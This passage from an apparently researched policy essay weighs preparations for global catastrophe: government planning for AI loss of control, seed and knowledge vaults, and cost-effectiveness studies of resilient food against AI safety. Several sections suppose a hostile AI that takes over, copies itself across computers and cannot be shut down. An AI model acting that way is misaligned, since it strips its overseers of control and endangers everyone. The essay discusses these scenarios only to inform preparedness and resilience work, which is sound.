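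The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' report on the bill, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), describes an earlier version that included a second study, of whether continuity plans were adequate for each risk. The enacted law dropped that study, so Congress asked how civilians would be fed but not whether the government could keep functioning.

The results so far are mixed:

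| Duty | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment under the 2022 Act | 23 December 2023 | Appeared around the end of October 2024 |
| Strategy for civilians' basic needs | None | No public version found |
| Exercise to test that strategy | One year after the strategy | No public record found |
| National Resilience Strategy | 16 June 2025 | Appeared in June 2026 |
| Review of continuity policy | 14 September 2025 | No replacement policy found |
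| National Risk Register | 13 November 2025 | Still a future task in June 2026 |

The date of the assessment comes from Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*. The Act sets no deadline for the strategy, so the one-year limit for testing it may never have started. A national exercise began in April 2026, but Legis1, summarising an analysis by Congress's research service, describes it as a test of coordination between federal, state and private organisations. The government has no formal system for tracking the lessons of such exercises, so officials may have to relearn some of them.

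The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) fits awkwardly with the Act. It calls for states, businesses and households to take more responsibility, with federal help for events that exceed their means, whereas the Act requires planners to assume that the states have already failed. It also calls for risk assessments to exclude "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios", which could easily rule out extinction scenarios. It supports spreading command and communications across the country, one of the better lessons of the Cold War. It treats AI as a tool for resilience and doesn't discuss losing control of it.

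### The 2024 assessment and its gap on AI

The homeland security department asked RAND to carry out the assessment. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes. They judged that the overall risk of global catastrophe had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade. They called the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain" and found little evidence for estimating it from observation or modelling.

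For each danger, they listed ways to prevent it, limit it and recover from it. The recovery measures for nuclear war include stocks of food and medicine and arrangements to keep government running. For AI, they marked response and recovery "not applicable" because the possible pathways and outcomes were too uncertain. They did list measures for earlier stages, such as pausing development until safety protocols exist and keeping the ability to withdraw a faulty system.

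This is hard to reconcile with Willis and colleagues' own findings. They say that AI makes nuclear war, pandemics and climate change more dangerous, and list recovery measures for all three. Those measures would work whether or not AI was involved. Willis and colleagues' reasoning applies better to a direct takeover, where nobody knows what would be left to recover. Even there, uncertainty is a reason to make preparations that work in many situations, such as keeping offline records, rather than none. They themselves recommend adapting plans to uncertainties that research can't resolve.

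### Whether any state plans for loss of control

China comes closest in its general emergency planning. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). That category could include loss of control, but it could equally cover hacking or misuse.

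In February 2026 the British minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament that the science department's AI risk register includes loss-of-control scenarios, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A register lists risks but doesn't set out how officials should respond. When an MP asked how departments coordinate their preparations for loss of control, another minister's reply began with the AI Security Institute's research, Parallel Parliament also records. In July the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) described a Home Defence Programme to join up military and civilian planning. The plan's overview of long-term threats discusses AI in terms of jobs, cyberattacks and deepfakes.

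The British government paid RAND to study preparedness for loss of control over AI, the House of Lords Library reports. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants ministers to have the power to direct AI companies during an emergency and restrict access to their models, according to Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies*.

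Some laws and codes also mention loss of control, including two listed in Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook*, California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Both set rules for developers but don't settle who would govern if the developers failed. The Future Society's *AI Security Policy* notes that California, New York and the EU now require companies to report AI incidents, but that no US federal plan covers an AI system crossing a dangerous threshold.

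Classified plans may go further than published ones. Britain bases its public risk register on a secret assessment, and the US keeps much of its continuity planning secret. But state governments, power companies and hospitals would have to carry out such a plan, and they can't rehearse one they haven't seen.

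## Whether seed and knowledge vaults would help survivors rebuild

If no government survived, people would have to rebuild with whatever seed, tools and knowledge they still had. How much a vault could help depends on how likely they would be to recover without it. If that chance is 95%, even a perfect vault could raise it by only five percentage points. If it is 40%, a vault could raise the chance by much more, but only if the survivors lacked seed or knowledge rather than fuel, people or a tolerable climate.

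### Whether the survivors would stay alive

The researcher Luisa Rodriguez studied the first step, whether survivors would avoid dying out, in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause human extinction?* She thought extinction "exceedingly unlikely" if half of humanity died but buildings and roads survived, "very unlikely" if 90% died in a war that also cooled the climate, and "fairly unlikely" if 99.99% died, leaving about 800,000 people. She expected the chance of extinction to pass 50% once the number of survivors fell to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

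She is optimistic partly because one to two billion people already live by subsistence farming. Others would have a "grace period" of perhaps one to ten years to learn, living on food, fuel and medicine left in shops and warehouses. The more people died, the longer these supplies would last, but fewer skills would remain.

Survivors would also be scattered. If eight million people lived in 800 separate groups, and each group had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them would die out is

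0.99⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 1 in 3,000.

This calculation assumes that the groups fail independently, and Rodriguez warns that it understates the risk if they don't. A 5% chance of a single cause that reaches every group would raise the risk of extinction about 150-fold. Droughts and local epidemics rarely reach every group, but a hostile AI might.

### Whether they would rebuild industry

People could survive for thousands of years without recovering modern technology. In the interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Rodriguez guessed that recovery would take a couple of thousand years at most. The population could recover much sooner. At the fastest growth rate on record, about 2.2% a year in the 1960s, a population grows tenfold in roughly a century, so even 800,000 people could become eight billion in a little over 400 years.

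The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord is also fairly optimistic. In *The Precipice* (2020) he counts at least seven places where civilisation arose independently, which suggests that it doesn't take extraordinary luck. Survivors would start with domesticated crops and animals, and with metal that had already been refined. Lewis Dartnell, whose book *The Knowledge* explains how to restart technology from scratch, told 80,000 Hours that even the badly rusted frame of a skyscraper would serve as rich ore a thousand years later.

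Fuel is harder to replace. Dartnell pointed out that people have already extracted the easily reached oil, although China and Russia still have a lot of coal near the surface. Ord thinks abandoned mines would make coal easier to reach than it was in the eighteenth century. Charcoal could smelt some iron, but making it requires forests, and nobody has shown that it could power an industrial revolution.

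*Irrecoverable collapse*, a forum post, gives other reasons for doubt. It cites the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears, who argue that populations don't automatically grow and that technological progress depends on having enough people. A small population could therefore stay small and poor for a very long time. According to the post, the first scientific revolution may also have been lucky, in which case a second wouldn't be inevitable. Industrialisation gives even less reason for optimism than farming, because it began independently only once, in Britain.

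Survivors might also face a hotter and less predictable climate, which could make farming harder. Farming began in several regions within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, when the weather became warmer and more stable. That suggests people will farm when the climate allows it, but also that farming depends heavily on the climate.

Losing institutions could do survivors as much harm as losing machines. No single person knows how to run a power grid, and even a complete set of manuals is of limited use without an organisation to train and pay engineers. Haydn Belfield, who wrote on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse*, thinks permanent collapse is unlikely but not impossible. He thinks the more important question is which political and ethical systems would dominate a recovered world, because they might be much worse than today's.

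### What past collapses can show

Riris and colleagues (2024) studied how earlier populations recovered from declines, using radiocarbon dates to reconstruct population changes in 16 regions over the last 30,000 years. Most declines lasted for decades or centuries. Societies that had been through more declines tended to recover faster, but modern societies have experienced few.

A complete restart would take roughly 5,000 years if each stage took as long as it did before. Farming took about 2,000 years to become established in the Near East, complex states typically took another 2,500 years to develop, and Europe took perhaps 500 years to industrialise. Survivors could be quicker because they would know what was possible, or slower because they might get stuck at any stage.

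A long recovery would leave people exposed to natural disasters they couldn't prevent. If the natural risk of extinction is 1 in 100,000 a year, shortening the recovery from 5,000 years to 2,000 would reduce the total risk from about 5% to about 2%. Rodriguez expects the natural risk to be low, because people lived as hunter-gatherers for so long. If it is 1 in a million a year, the same faster recovery would reduce the total risk by only 0.3 percentage points.

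Famous past collapses are poor models for a global one. In *Goliath's Curse*, which Grist quotes, Luke Kemp writes that a peasant in Spain might barely have noticed the fall of Rome. *The people's history of collapse* adds that the end of an empire could mean the end of slavery for some poor people. But most Romans lived close to their food, whereas billions of people now depend on distant farms, factories and power stations.

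In a more modern example, the atomic bomb destroyed or badly damaged about 90% of Hiroshima's buildings, yet some trains ran within days and a bank whose staff had died soon reopened. But the rest of Japan could send people, money and materials. No historical case shows what happens when every country needs that help at once.

### The seed vault in the Arctic

Farmers have lost crop varieties to war, fire and neglect. About 1,700 genebanks worldwide store seed, and the Svalbard Global Seed Vault keeps spare copies. Norway opened it in 2008 inside a mountain on Spitsbergen, an island roughly halfway between the Norwegian mainland and the North Pole. Staff seal the seed in foil packets and store it at −18°C. If the refrigeration failed, the frozen ground would keep the seed below 0°C for a long time, though it would age faster.

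The Svalbard Global Seed Vault held 1,401,285 samples in June 2026, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault Crosses Major Milestone* (2026). Genebanks added more than 16,000 in October, including Ukraine's first deposit since Russia's full-scale invasion, bringing the total to about 1.42 million (Xinhua, *Ukraine deposits seeds in Norway's Arctic vault for 1st time since 2022*, 2026). Masud (2026) estimates in *Inside Svalbard* that the vault holds around 40–50% of the world's unique agricultural seed collections.

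The war in Syria gave the vault its first real test. The International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas (ICARDA) kept a major collection near Aleppo, and the fighting cut scientists off from the collection. In 2015 they took back about 38,000 of the samples they had stored in Svalbard, and they withdrew more in 2017 and 2019. They grew the plants in Lebanon and Morocco, harvested new seed and sent copies back to Svalbard. ICARDA was still making deposits in June 2026.

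The system worked, but it relied on aircraft, trained staff, safe farmland and a surviving centre to reclaim the seed. The vault releases seed only to the depositors who own it. After a global collapse, those depositors might no longer exist, and few survivors could sail to the vault, at 78 degrees north.

The vault also needs maintenance. In October 2016, an unusually large amount of water got in, according to Wikipedia's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault*. The water froze in the entrance tunnel before reaching the seeds, and Norway later rebuilt the tunnel to make it watertight. After a collapse, there might be nobody to make such repairs.

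### From a packet of seed to a field

The vault preserves genetic variety but does not hold enough seed to plant a country's fields. A sample typically contains about 500 seeds. Plant breeders want them because an old variety may resist a disease or tolerate drought or heat, and breeders can cross these traits into a modern crop.

Suppose survivors obtained one sample of wheat and harvested forty grains for every one they sowed. After three seasons they would have

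500 × 40³ = 32 million seeds.

At about 0.04 grams each, these seeds would weigh 1.3 tonnes, enough to sow roughly ten hectares. A fourth harvest at the same rate would yield about 51 tonnes, which could feed some 220 people for a year. The growers would need other food until then, and every crop would have to succeed.

Forty grains harvested for each one sown is also a good yield. Medieval English farmers, who scattered seed by hand and had no artificial fertiliser, often got only about four. At that rate, reaching 32 million seeds would take eight seasons instead of three.

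A 50-kilogram sack of untreated wheat holds about 1.25 million grains, 2,500 times as many as the sample, so in the first years survivors would do much better to save some of the grain in local stores for planting. The same applies to cool-tolerant crops, which farmers would need by the shipload after a nuclear war. Maize is a partial exception. Many farmers now buy hybrid maize, whose saved seed gives uneven and usually poorer crops, so older varieties in regional genebanks could be valuable quite soon.

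The Svalbard seed vault would matter most later in a recovery, if farming had revived but a disease was destroying the few crop varieties people still grew. By then, someone might again be able to reach the Arctic and breed plants.

### Storing knowledge

Seed is of little use to people who don't know how to grow it, and medicine, metalworking and chemistry also depend on knowledge. Several projects store knowledge in unusually durable forms. The Arctic World Archive keeps records on photographic film in a former coal mine on Svalbard, including 21 terabytes of code from the software site GitHub. Memory of Mankind stores printed ceramic tablets in an Austrian salt mine. The Long Now Foundation's Rosetta Disk holds about 13,000 tiny pages, mostly descriptions of languages, on a piece of nickel that fits in the hand.

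The table compares these with ordinary manuals and with language models that run offline on a computer. The lifetimes of film, ceramic and nickel are their makers' estimates, because nobody has been able to observe the materials for that long.

| Medium | Likely lifetime | What a reader needs | Access after a collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed manuals | Decades to centuries, if dry | Eyesight and literacy | Copies in many towns |
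| Film | 500 years or more | A lens for text; a scanner and computer for coded data | One remote Arctic site |
| Ceramic tablets | Many thousands of years | Eyesight; a lens for the smallest print | One mine, marked on tokens that participants keep |
| Etched nickel | 2,000–10,000 years | A microscope | A small number of disks |
| Offline language model | Perhaps 5–20 years | A working computer and electricity | Computers in many homes and offices |

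The most durable media are generally the hardest to reach or read. For example, the Arch Mission Foundation has tried to place a nickel archive on the Moon, where only a society with rockets could retrieve it.

A language model would soon stop working as batteries and drives failed, but until then it could answer questions from people who didn't know which book to look in. It could also translate instructions and adapt them to the tools available. But it might give the wrong dose for a medicine, and survivors would have few ways to check. It would be sensible for survivors to spend the first few years copying its most useful answers onto paper and testing them while some doctors and engineers were still alive.

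### Finding, reading and using it

Finding information would probably not be the main problem for the first generation of survivors. Rodriguez looked at European expeditions whose members starved where local people lived well, because the Europeans didn't know how to find or prepare the food. She found almost all the knowledge that would have saved them in a popular survival handbook. Millions of such books would survive most catastrophes.

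Knowing a technique is different from being able to perform it, though, and small communities can lose skills they once had. Rodriguez gave the example of Polynesian islanders who forgot how to build boats. Each pupil is likely to be a little worse than an expert teacher, so a community needs many pupils for one to match the teacher.

Dartnell complains that libraries explain how people do things now, with tools that a ruined society wouldn't have. He wants an archive that leads readers from one stage to the next, with different starting points depending on how much they have lost. Some steps are simple. He made glass in a weekend from sand, seashells and soda ash, and survivors could shape such glass into lenses for a microscope. They could then confirm that germs exist, which he considers one of the most important ideas to preserve.

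Over centuries, language also becomes an obstacle. English speakers can follow much of Shakespeare, who wrote about 400 years ago, but they have to study Old English to read *Beowulf*, which is about a thousand years old. *Irrecoverable collapse* notes that researchers have worked on storing data in DNA, quartz glass and diamond, but have done very little on making an archive understandable to people whose language and culture have changed.

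*Shortening and enlightening dark ages* proposes giving a prototype cache of knowledge to people with different levels of skill and testing how well they can rebuild in a simulated catastrophe. The design would be improved until at least 10% of attempts succeeded, and then 10,000 caches would be buried around the world. Some would be in well-known places, while others would stay hidden until an automatic broadcast revealed them or later generations solved a treasure hunt.

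This seems a better plan than a single indestructible library, because a cache near survivors could help them more than a perfect archive in the Arctic. The 10% target also reflects how hard the task is. Dartnell tried to interest television companies in leaving engineers and scientists on an island for a year to see how far they got, but nobody made the programme.

### After an AI catastrophe

Vaults could help survivors rebuild if AI helped to cause a nuclear war, a pandemic or a long power failure. They could also help if a hostile AI killed most people and then broke down.

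An archive needs no food or air, so it could more easily than a refuge outlast an AI that eventually ran out of spare parts. A ceramic tablet could survive in the ground for a thousand years, but it would be useful only if people were still alive to dig it up.

If the AI stayed in control, stored seed might help survivors feed themselves where the AI let them farm. Stored knowledge would help less, because the AI could stop them from rebuilding advanced industry, and neither would give them back control of their future.

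Digital archives might also go unused after an AI catastrophe, because survivors could reasonably refuse to switch on an old computer, let alone trust a language model's advice. They would not have the same reason to distrust records on paper, film or ceramic.

### Rebuilding the same danger

Survivors who rebuild successfully could eventually develop AI again. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* defines recovery as regaining technology up to, but not beyond, the point at which a civilisation could cause its own collapse, so a recovered civilisation would face that danger again. The post also raises the concern that civilisation could collapse repeatedly, with each recovery harder than the last as easily reached resources and information from earlier civilisations run out.

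An archive could therefore make things worse. Suppose survivors have an 80% chance of recovering and, if they do, a 50% chance of getting through the dangerous period. Their overall chance of lasting success is 40%. An archive that raises the chance of recovery to 90% increases the overall chance to 45%. But if it also helps them reach advanced AI before they have institutions able to control it, their chance of getting through the dangerous period might drop to 40%, and the overall chance would fall to 36%. An archive that did nothing to help recovery, but carried a warning that raised the chance of getting through the dangerous period to 60%, would increase the overall chance to 48%.

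These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the choice of contents matters. An archive could explain sanitation, farming and basic electricity in detail but leave out how to make advanced chips and train large models. The omission would only delay the danger from AI, since people could invent these technologies again. Survivors would also go longer without the benefits of computing.

A useful warning would need to explain what happened, because survivors might know only that the power failed or that people fell ill. It could describe how developers trained systems without a reliable way to check their goals, how copies spread across many computers, why people couldn't shut them down, and which safeguards had worked. It would also need to include enough evidence for readers to distinguish it from a legend.

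Nuclear waste disposal provides a precedent for long-term warnings. In the early 1990s Sandia National Laboratories asked experts to design markers that would keep people away from a burial site in New Mexico for 10,000 years. They had to plan for readers who knew no present-day language, and for the possibility that an imposing monument would attract treasure hunters. A warning about AI would be harder to make effective, because AI would be useful as well as dangerous. A society struggling with disease might decide that the risk was worth taking.

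The most urgent warning might be for the first generation of survivors, who could scavenge a powerful model's stored weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) from a data centre and run the model without knowing how to build one. Most of the data centre's drives would probably be unreadable within a few decades. Until then, a printed notice telling people which machines to leave switched off could be more useful than a message that lasts 10,000 years.

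## Whether the money would do more good in prevention

Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) make the most direct comparison between paying for back-ups and paying to prevent an AI catastrophe. In *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, they conclude that a dollar does more for humanity's long-term future if it goes to resilient food than if it goes to AI safety, by which they mean research to stop highly capable AI from causing a catastrophe. Three of the four authors have ties to ALLFED, which would benefit if funders agreed.

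### Resilient food against AI safety

The paper measures both options by the share of humanity's future value that each dollar should save. For food, the core of the calculation is

The plans' expected benefit per unit of cost is (yearly chance of nuclear war) × (years the plans stay useful) × (share of the future a war would destroy) × (share of that loss the plans would prevent) ÷ (cost of the plans).

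With the average inputs from one version of the model, the product of the first four terms is 0.6% × 20 × 42% × 30%, or about 1.5% of the future's value, for roughly $80 million of research and planning. The model adds a similar calculation for smaller disasters that cut world food production by about 10%.

For AI safety, the paper assumes a roughly 5% chance that AI destroys humanity's future. It also assumes that about 500 safety researchers will be working when dangerous systems arrive, and that doubling their work would avert 3% of the bad outcomes. Each new researcher costs $6 million over a career and draws one or two others into the field.

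Nobody can measure most of these quantities, so the paper uses Monte Carlo simulations, in two versions. The first combines Denkenberger's inputs with a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes. The survey went to 32 people, and eight replied, including two of the paper's authors. The second uses Sandberg's estimates, which are often very different. The survey's average answer was that a full-scale nuclear war would destroy 42% of the future's value, while Sandberg's estimate averaged 7%. For a 10% food shortfall, the figures were 13% and 0.03%.

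Because returns diminish, the value of a dollar also depends on how much others have already spent. The paper assumes that when total spending doubles, the next dollar does half as much good. By 2022, less than $1 million had gone directly to preparing resilient food for a catastrophe, which made the next dollar look very valuable. The paper compares that dollar with one spent on AI safety after the field has already received $3 billion.

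| Dollar for food | Survey version: times better than AI safety | Survey version: confidence | Sandberg's version: times better | Sandberg's version: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next one, in 2022 | 400 | 98% | 100 | 99% |
| The average one | 20 | 92% | 10 | 97% |
| The 100-millionth | 6 | 84% | 3–4 | 93% |

The confidence figures show how often food came out ahead in the simulation. An 84% result means that food has an 84% chance of being the better choice only if the model's structure and inputs are right. The authors say that the difficulty of predicting civilisation's long-run course significantly lowers their overall confidence.

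The result in the survey version depends most on how much of the future a 10% food shortfall would destroy, which is also the input on which the two versions differ most. The result in Sandberg's version depends most on the yearly chance of nuclear war. AI safety becomes the better use of the next dollar only if three inputs in the survey version, or five in Sandberg's, are all set to the pessimistic ends of their ranges.

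### What the reviewers objected to

The Unjournal, which publishes open reviews of research, asked three specialists to assess the paper. Their overall ratings were 40, 65 and 80 out of 100.

The lowest came from Alex Bates, who has worked on cost-effectiveness for ten years. Bates thought the paper should have compared each option with doing nothing. Without that comparison, a mediocre case for food could look excellent beside a poor case for AI safety, and the analysis might not show if both were harmful. Bates also criticised the tiny survey and described Sandberg's version as another survey with one respondent. The agreement between the two versions is therefore weak support for the conclusion.

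Bates thought two other objections could reverse the result. The paper gives benefits in the far future the same weight as benefits today and doesn't test any other weighting. It also assumes that about $86 million would prevent a large part of the long-term harm from a full-scale nuclear war, which Bates called "prima facie absurd". That sum covers research and planning but not the cost of producing and distributing food after the war. Bates concluded that it would be premature to move money from AI safety to food based on this paper alone.

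The other reviewers were more favourable but raised concerns. Anca Hanea, who studies decisions under uncertainty, questioned whether the models could treat nuclear and AI risk as independent. The political scientist Scott Janzwood, who disclosed a friendship with Sandberg, worried that policymakers would mistake the 84% for a frequency observed in experiments.

In their reply, the authors said they wanted to attract more money to resilient food, not to take it from AI safety. They accepted that their cost estimate was probably too low and agreed that future work should examine the weight given to later benefits. They added that Sandberg had not seen the inputs to the survey version, and that their probability of nuclear war left out deliberate attacks and any war involving China.

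The objection about cost seems the most damaging. If the programme cost ten times as much and achieved no more, the average dollar spent on it would do only twice as much good as a dollar spent on AI safety in the survey version, and about as much in Sandberg's. The objection about future benefits affects the ranking less, because giving those benefits less weight would lower the estimated value of both the programme and AI safety work.

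### How the inputs have aged

The paper cited the language model GPT-3 as evidence that AI was becoming more general. It estimated that AI safety then received about $10 million a year and argued that food should receive more than that in the near term. Vasco Grilo later estimated the 2023 figure at about $114 million. That weakens the argument about near-term budgets but doesn't change the main comparison, which already assumes that AI safety has received $3 billion. If the field now has many more than 500 researchers, each additional one probably matters less, which would favour food.

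AI's faster progress mostly weakens the case for spending on food. The model assumes that food plans would stay useful for about 20 years in one version and 75 in the other, and that highly capable AI would cut this period short, either by destroying humanity or by providing much better technology. If the plans stayed useful for only five years and nothing else changed, the 100-millionth dollar spent on food would do about 1.5 times as much good as a dollar spent on AI safety in the survey version, but only about a quarter as much in Sandberg's. The first dollars would still do more good if spent on food in both versions.

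AI may also have made nuclear war more likely, which would make emergency food more valuable, but the paper's separate models can't represent that. Its percentages are therefore a poor guide to budgets in late 2026. Its more durable finding is that a field with almost no funding may still have cheap, useful work to do.

### Preparing for a loss of power

A companion estimate, *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, covers disasters that disable electricity and industry, including a deliberate shutdown to stop a rogue AI. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues propose spending about $30 million on emergency radios, government plans and tested instructions for farming without machines. Ten large shortwave stations and 4,000 receivers, with their own power supplies, would cost about $5 million and put 80% of the world's people within a day's walk of a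 receiver that could print instructions.

The last dollar spent on the programme did more good than spending on AI safety in 88% of runs of the version based partly on a conference poll, and in 50% of runs of Sandberg's version. Both versions gave at least 99% confidence that the first dollar would do more good if spent on preparing for a loss of power than on AI safety.

These percentages can be misleading because they don't show how much better one option is than the other. In the version with the 50% result, the last dollar does, on average, only a twentieth as much good as a dollar for AI safety. AI safety does less good half the time, but occasionally it does enormously more. Someone who wants the highest expected benefit should therefore fund AI safety in that version. The food and power estimates shouldn't count as independent evidence, because they share authors and the same basic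 model of AI safety.

### How much of the future a nuclear war would destroy

Other estimates of the value of emergency food vary widely. In 2022 a researcher without a science background spent about 20 hours on the question and estimated that large pilot projects for resilient food would cost $260 million for each 0.01 percentage point reduction in existential risk, with a plausible range of $2.2 million to $2.7 billion. In their reply to the reviewers, Denkenberger and colleagues gave a figure equivalent to about $2 million for each 0.01% of humanity's future preserved.

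Most of the gap comes from one input, the share of humanity's future that a full-scale nuclear war would destroy. The range is 1% to 90% in the food paper's survey version but only 0.12% to 2% in the pilot estimate, partly because the pilot estimate counts little besides the effects of food shortages. Some of those who gave high figures were thinking of less direct harm, such as a traumatised world giving its first highly capable AI worse values.

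Grilo, who has worked for ALLFED as a contractor, thinks even the lower figures are far too high for extinction itself. Grilo's estimate multiplies three probabilities:

- a 1.31% chance each year that someone uses a nuclear weapon in war;
- a 4.22% chance that the world would then produce too little food for everyone;
- a one-in-a-million chance that such a shortage would lead to extinction.

The product is about 1 in 2 billion a year. Grilo then combined this with a much lower estimate based on the history of war deaths and got about 6 in a trillion. The superforecasters' median for the years to 2050 is roughly 600,000 times higher. If Grilo is right, even an $80 million food programme that removed all the risk for 20 years would cost about $67 trillion per 0.01 percentage points of risk removed.

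The last of the three steps is the weakest. Grilo took the one-in-a-million figure from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, which is about a million years. One critic pointed out that this is the risk in an ordinary year, not in a year of worldwide famine. Another argued that nobody can be sure enough of a model like this to rely on such a small number. If there is even a 10% chance that the true risk is above 1 in 100,000, the average risk must be above 1 in a million. How Grilo combined the two estimates also matters, because an ordinary average would have been almost 50 times higher.

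Grilo's criticism is still reasonable, because people tend to choose round percentages for events they can't picture, and estimates of small probabilities can easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand. Grilo concludes that funders should judge protection against nuclear war by the lives it would save, as they would judge a health programme, and should fund work on AI if their aim is to prevent extinction. Many people who reject the tiny estimate could accept that advice, since most forecasters also think AI is much more likely than nuclear war to end humanity.

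### How much future people count

Economists usually give later benefits less weight. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a benefit 100 years from now counts for about a nineteenth of the same benefit today, and a benefit 500 years from now counts for less than a two-millionth. At that rate, the distant descendants of the people in a refuge count for almost nothing, but without discounting they could outweigh everyone now alive.

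Part of the usual discount reflects the expectation that later generations will be richer, which doesn't apply to survivors of a collapse. The rest is a moral judgement about whether a life matters less because it comes later, and a better simulation can't settle that. Planners could report results with and without discounting, so readers know when a recommendation depends on it.

### Whether back-ups make leaders more reckless

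A government that expects its people to survive a disaster may do less to prevent it, a problem called moral hazard. Denkenberger and colleagues tried to estimate this effect for nuclear war. They reason that the discovery of nuclear winter raised expected deaths about tenfold, from hundreds of millions to billions. Arsenals then shrank by about 20% before the Cold War ended, which may have reduced the damage from a war by about 10%. From this weak response, they infer that moral hazard would cancel about 1% of the benefit of food plans. The two versions of their model use average reductions of 4% and 0.4%.

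The same history could support a larger figure. If a tenfold rise in expected deaths led to 10% less damage, food plans that reversed the rise might also undo that reduction. This history is also only one case. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev gave nuclear winter as one reason for cutting weapons, but the Soviet Union was also running out of money.

For a loss of electrical power, Denkenberger and colleagues assume no moral hazard on average. Utilities might spend less on protecting the grid if they knew a back-up existed, but terrorists might also see less point in attacking it. This assumption doesn't cover the behaviour of AI developers. An executive with a private bunker has some reason to accept a risk that everyone else would refuse. A public food store gives the executive no special protection, so moral hazard is probably a stronger objection to shelters for decision-makers than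 to measures that protect everyone.

### Who gets in and who gets fed

A refuge for 150 people would hold about one person in 53 million. Jebari's proposal to draft residents at random is fairer than selling places, but it favours people aged 18 to 40, and a refuge may also need doctors and farmers. A planner who selects for survival has to turn people away because of their age, health or skills. The public might accept such selection for a submarine crew but object to paying for a shelter that excludes them.

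Food raises the problem on a much larger scale, because the poorest people might be unable to buy it. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival might not mind which countries ate, as long as enough did. One participant in an online discussion took this reasoning further and concluded that protecting the food supply would do more harm than good in 59 of 145 countries, because it would increase the influence of countries with poor social and economic conditions. Most people would see that conclusion as a reason to reject the method, which judges lives by their effect on the distant future and so can rank starving people by the power of their governments. Estimates of cost per unit of risk don't show whether they rely on such a ranking.

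### Measures that also help in smaller disasters

Much of the case for emergency food doesn't depend on the risk of extinction. Denkenberger and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that preparing for 10% food shortfalls could save lives for $0.20 to $400 each. They put AI safety at $16 to $12,000 per life, counting only people alive today, and the best global health programmes at $900 to $7,000. Several droughts at once, a crop disease or a volcanic eruption could cause a 10% shortfall, which is also more likely than a full-scale nuclear war.

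In Sandberg's version, preparing for these smaller shortfalls is about a hundredth as valuable as preparing for nuclear war if only the small chance of extinction counts. But it may still be one of the best ways anywhere to spend money on saving lives, so the authors suggest that some of the funding could come from humanitarian aid, which they estimate at about $30 billion a year.

Bates doubted the economics behind the lowest cost estimates. If new foods would be affordable to poor people when grain prices rise, companies could make large profits by selling them in a crisis, and might develop them without charitable funding. That seems more likely for foods that already sell in normal years, such as protein for animal feed, than for plans that would earn nothing until a disaster.

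It makes sense to count all of a measure's benefits, but counting everyday benefits only for back-ups would bias the comparison with prevention. Better cybersecurity also stops ordinary crime, and safer AI is more useful to its customers. Counting everyday benefits could also change what planners build. A food programme designed for 10% shortfalls might concentrate on prices and trade and never test whether factories could feed a country through years of cold.

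### The case for resilience in 2026

Support for resilience has recently come from people who are not mainly concerned with extinction. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announces a new research organisation, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience "the most neglected component" of society's defences against AI. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and capable models to remain widely available, so they don't think aligning models and restricting access to them will be enough. They also expect the speed of society's transformation to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how quickly AI improves.

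Kapoor and colleagues argue for helping institutions and workers adapt to AI, not for leaving survivors after a catastrophe, so their argument doesn't support building bunkers. It does challenge one assumption behind spending everything on prevention, that a sufficiently powerful AI would overcome every human obstacle. They point out that many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics share this belief.

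At RAND, Jackson makes the case in terms of national advantage. Countries that adopt AI will also suffer from its accidents and misuse, so the eventual winner may be the country with the most benefit left after paying for the damage. Suppose AI brings the leading country benefits worth $100 billion a year and costs it $98 billion, leaving $2 billion. A rival that starts ten years later with the same benefits but 5% lower costs keeps $6.9 billion a year, and its total overtakes the leader's about four years after it starts. Jackson uses the same 5% advantage to show how a more resilient country could overtake the leader, but the other figures here are invented.

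All four of Jackson's scenarios stop short of human extinction, and even the worst is "near catastrophic". Governments have two advantages with incidents on that scale that they wouldn't have with extinction. They can learn from one incident before the next, and they can recover their costs, which gives them a reason to invest even if they aren't concerned about future generations.

*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper on AI in essential American services, raises a similar concern about infrastructure, warning that operators are adopting AI faster than they can guard against the risks. A government persuaded by these arguments might pay for water systems that staff can run by hand and hospitals that can work without their computers. Both would also help in some of the worst catastrophes. But the government would have no particular reason to build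 a refuge or stock food for a ten-year winter, and advocates of those measures still have to base their case on the small chance that everything else fails.
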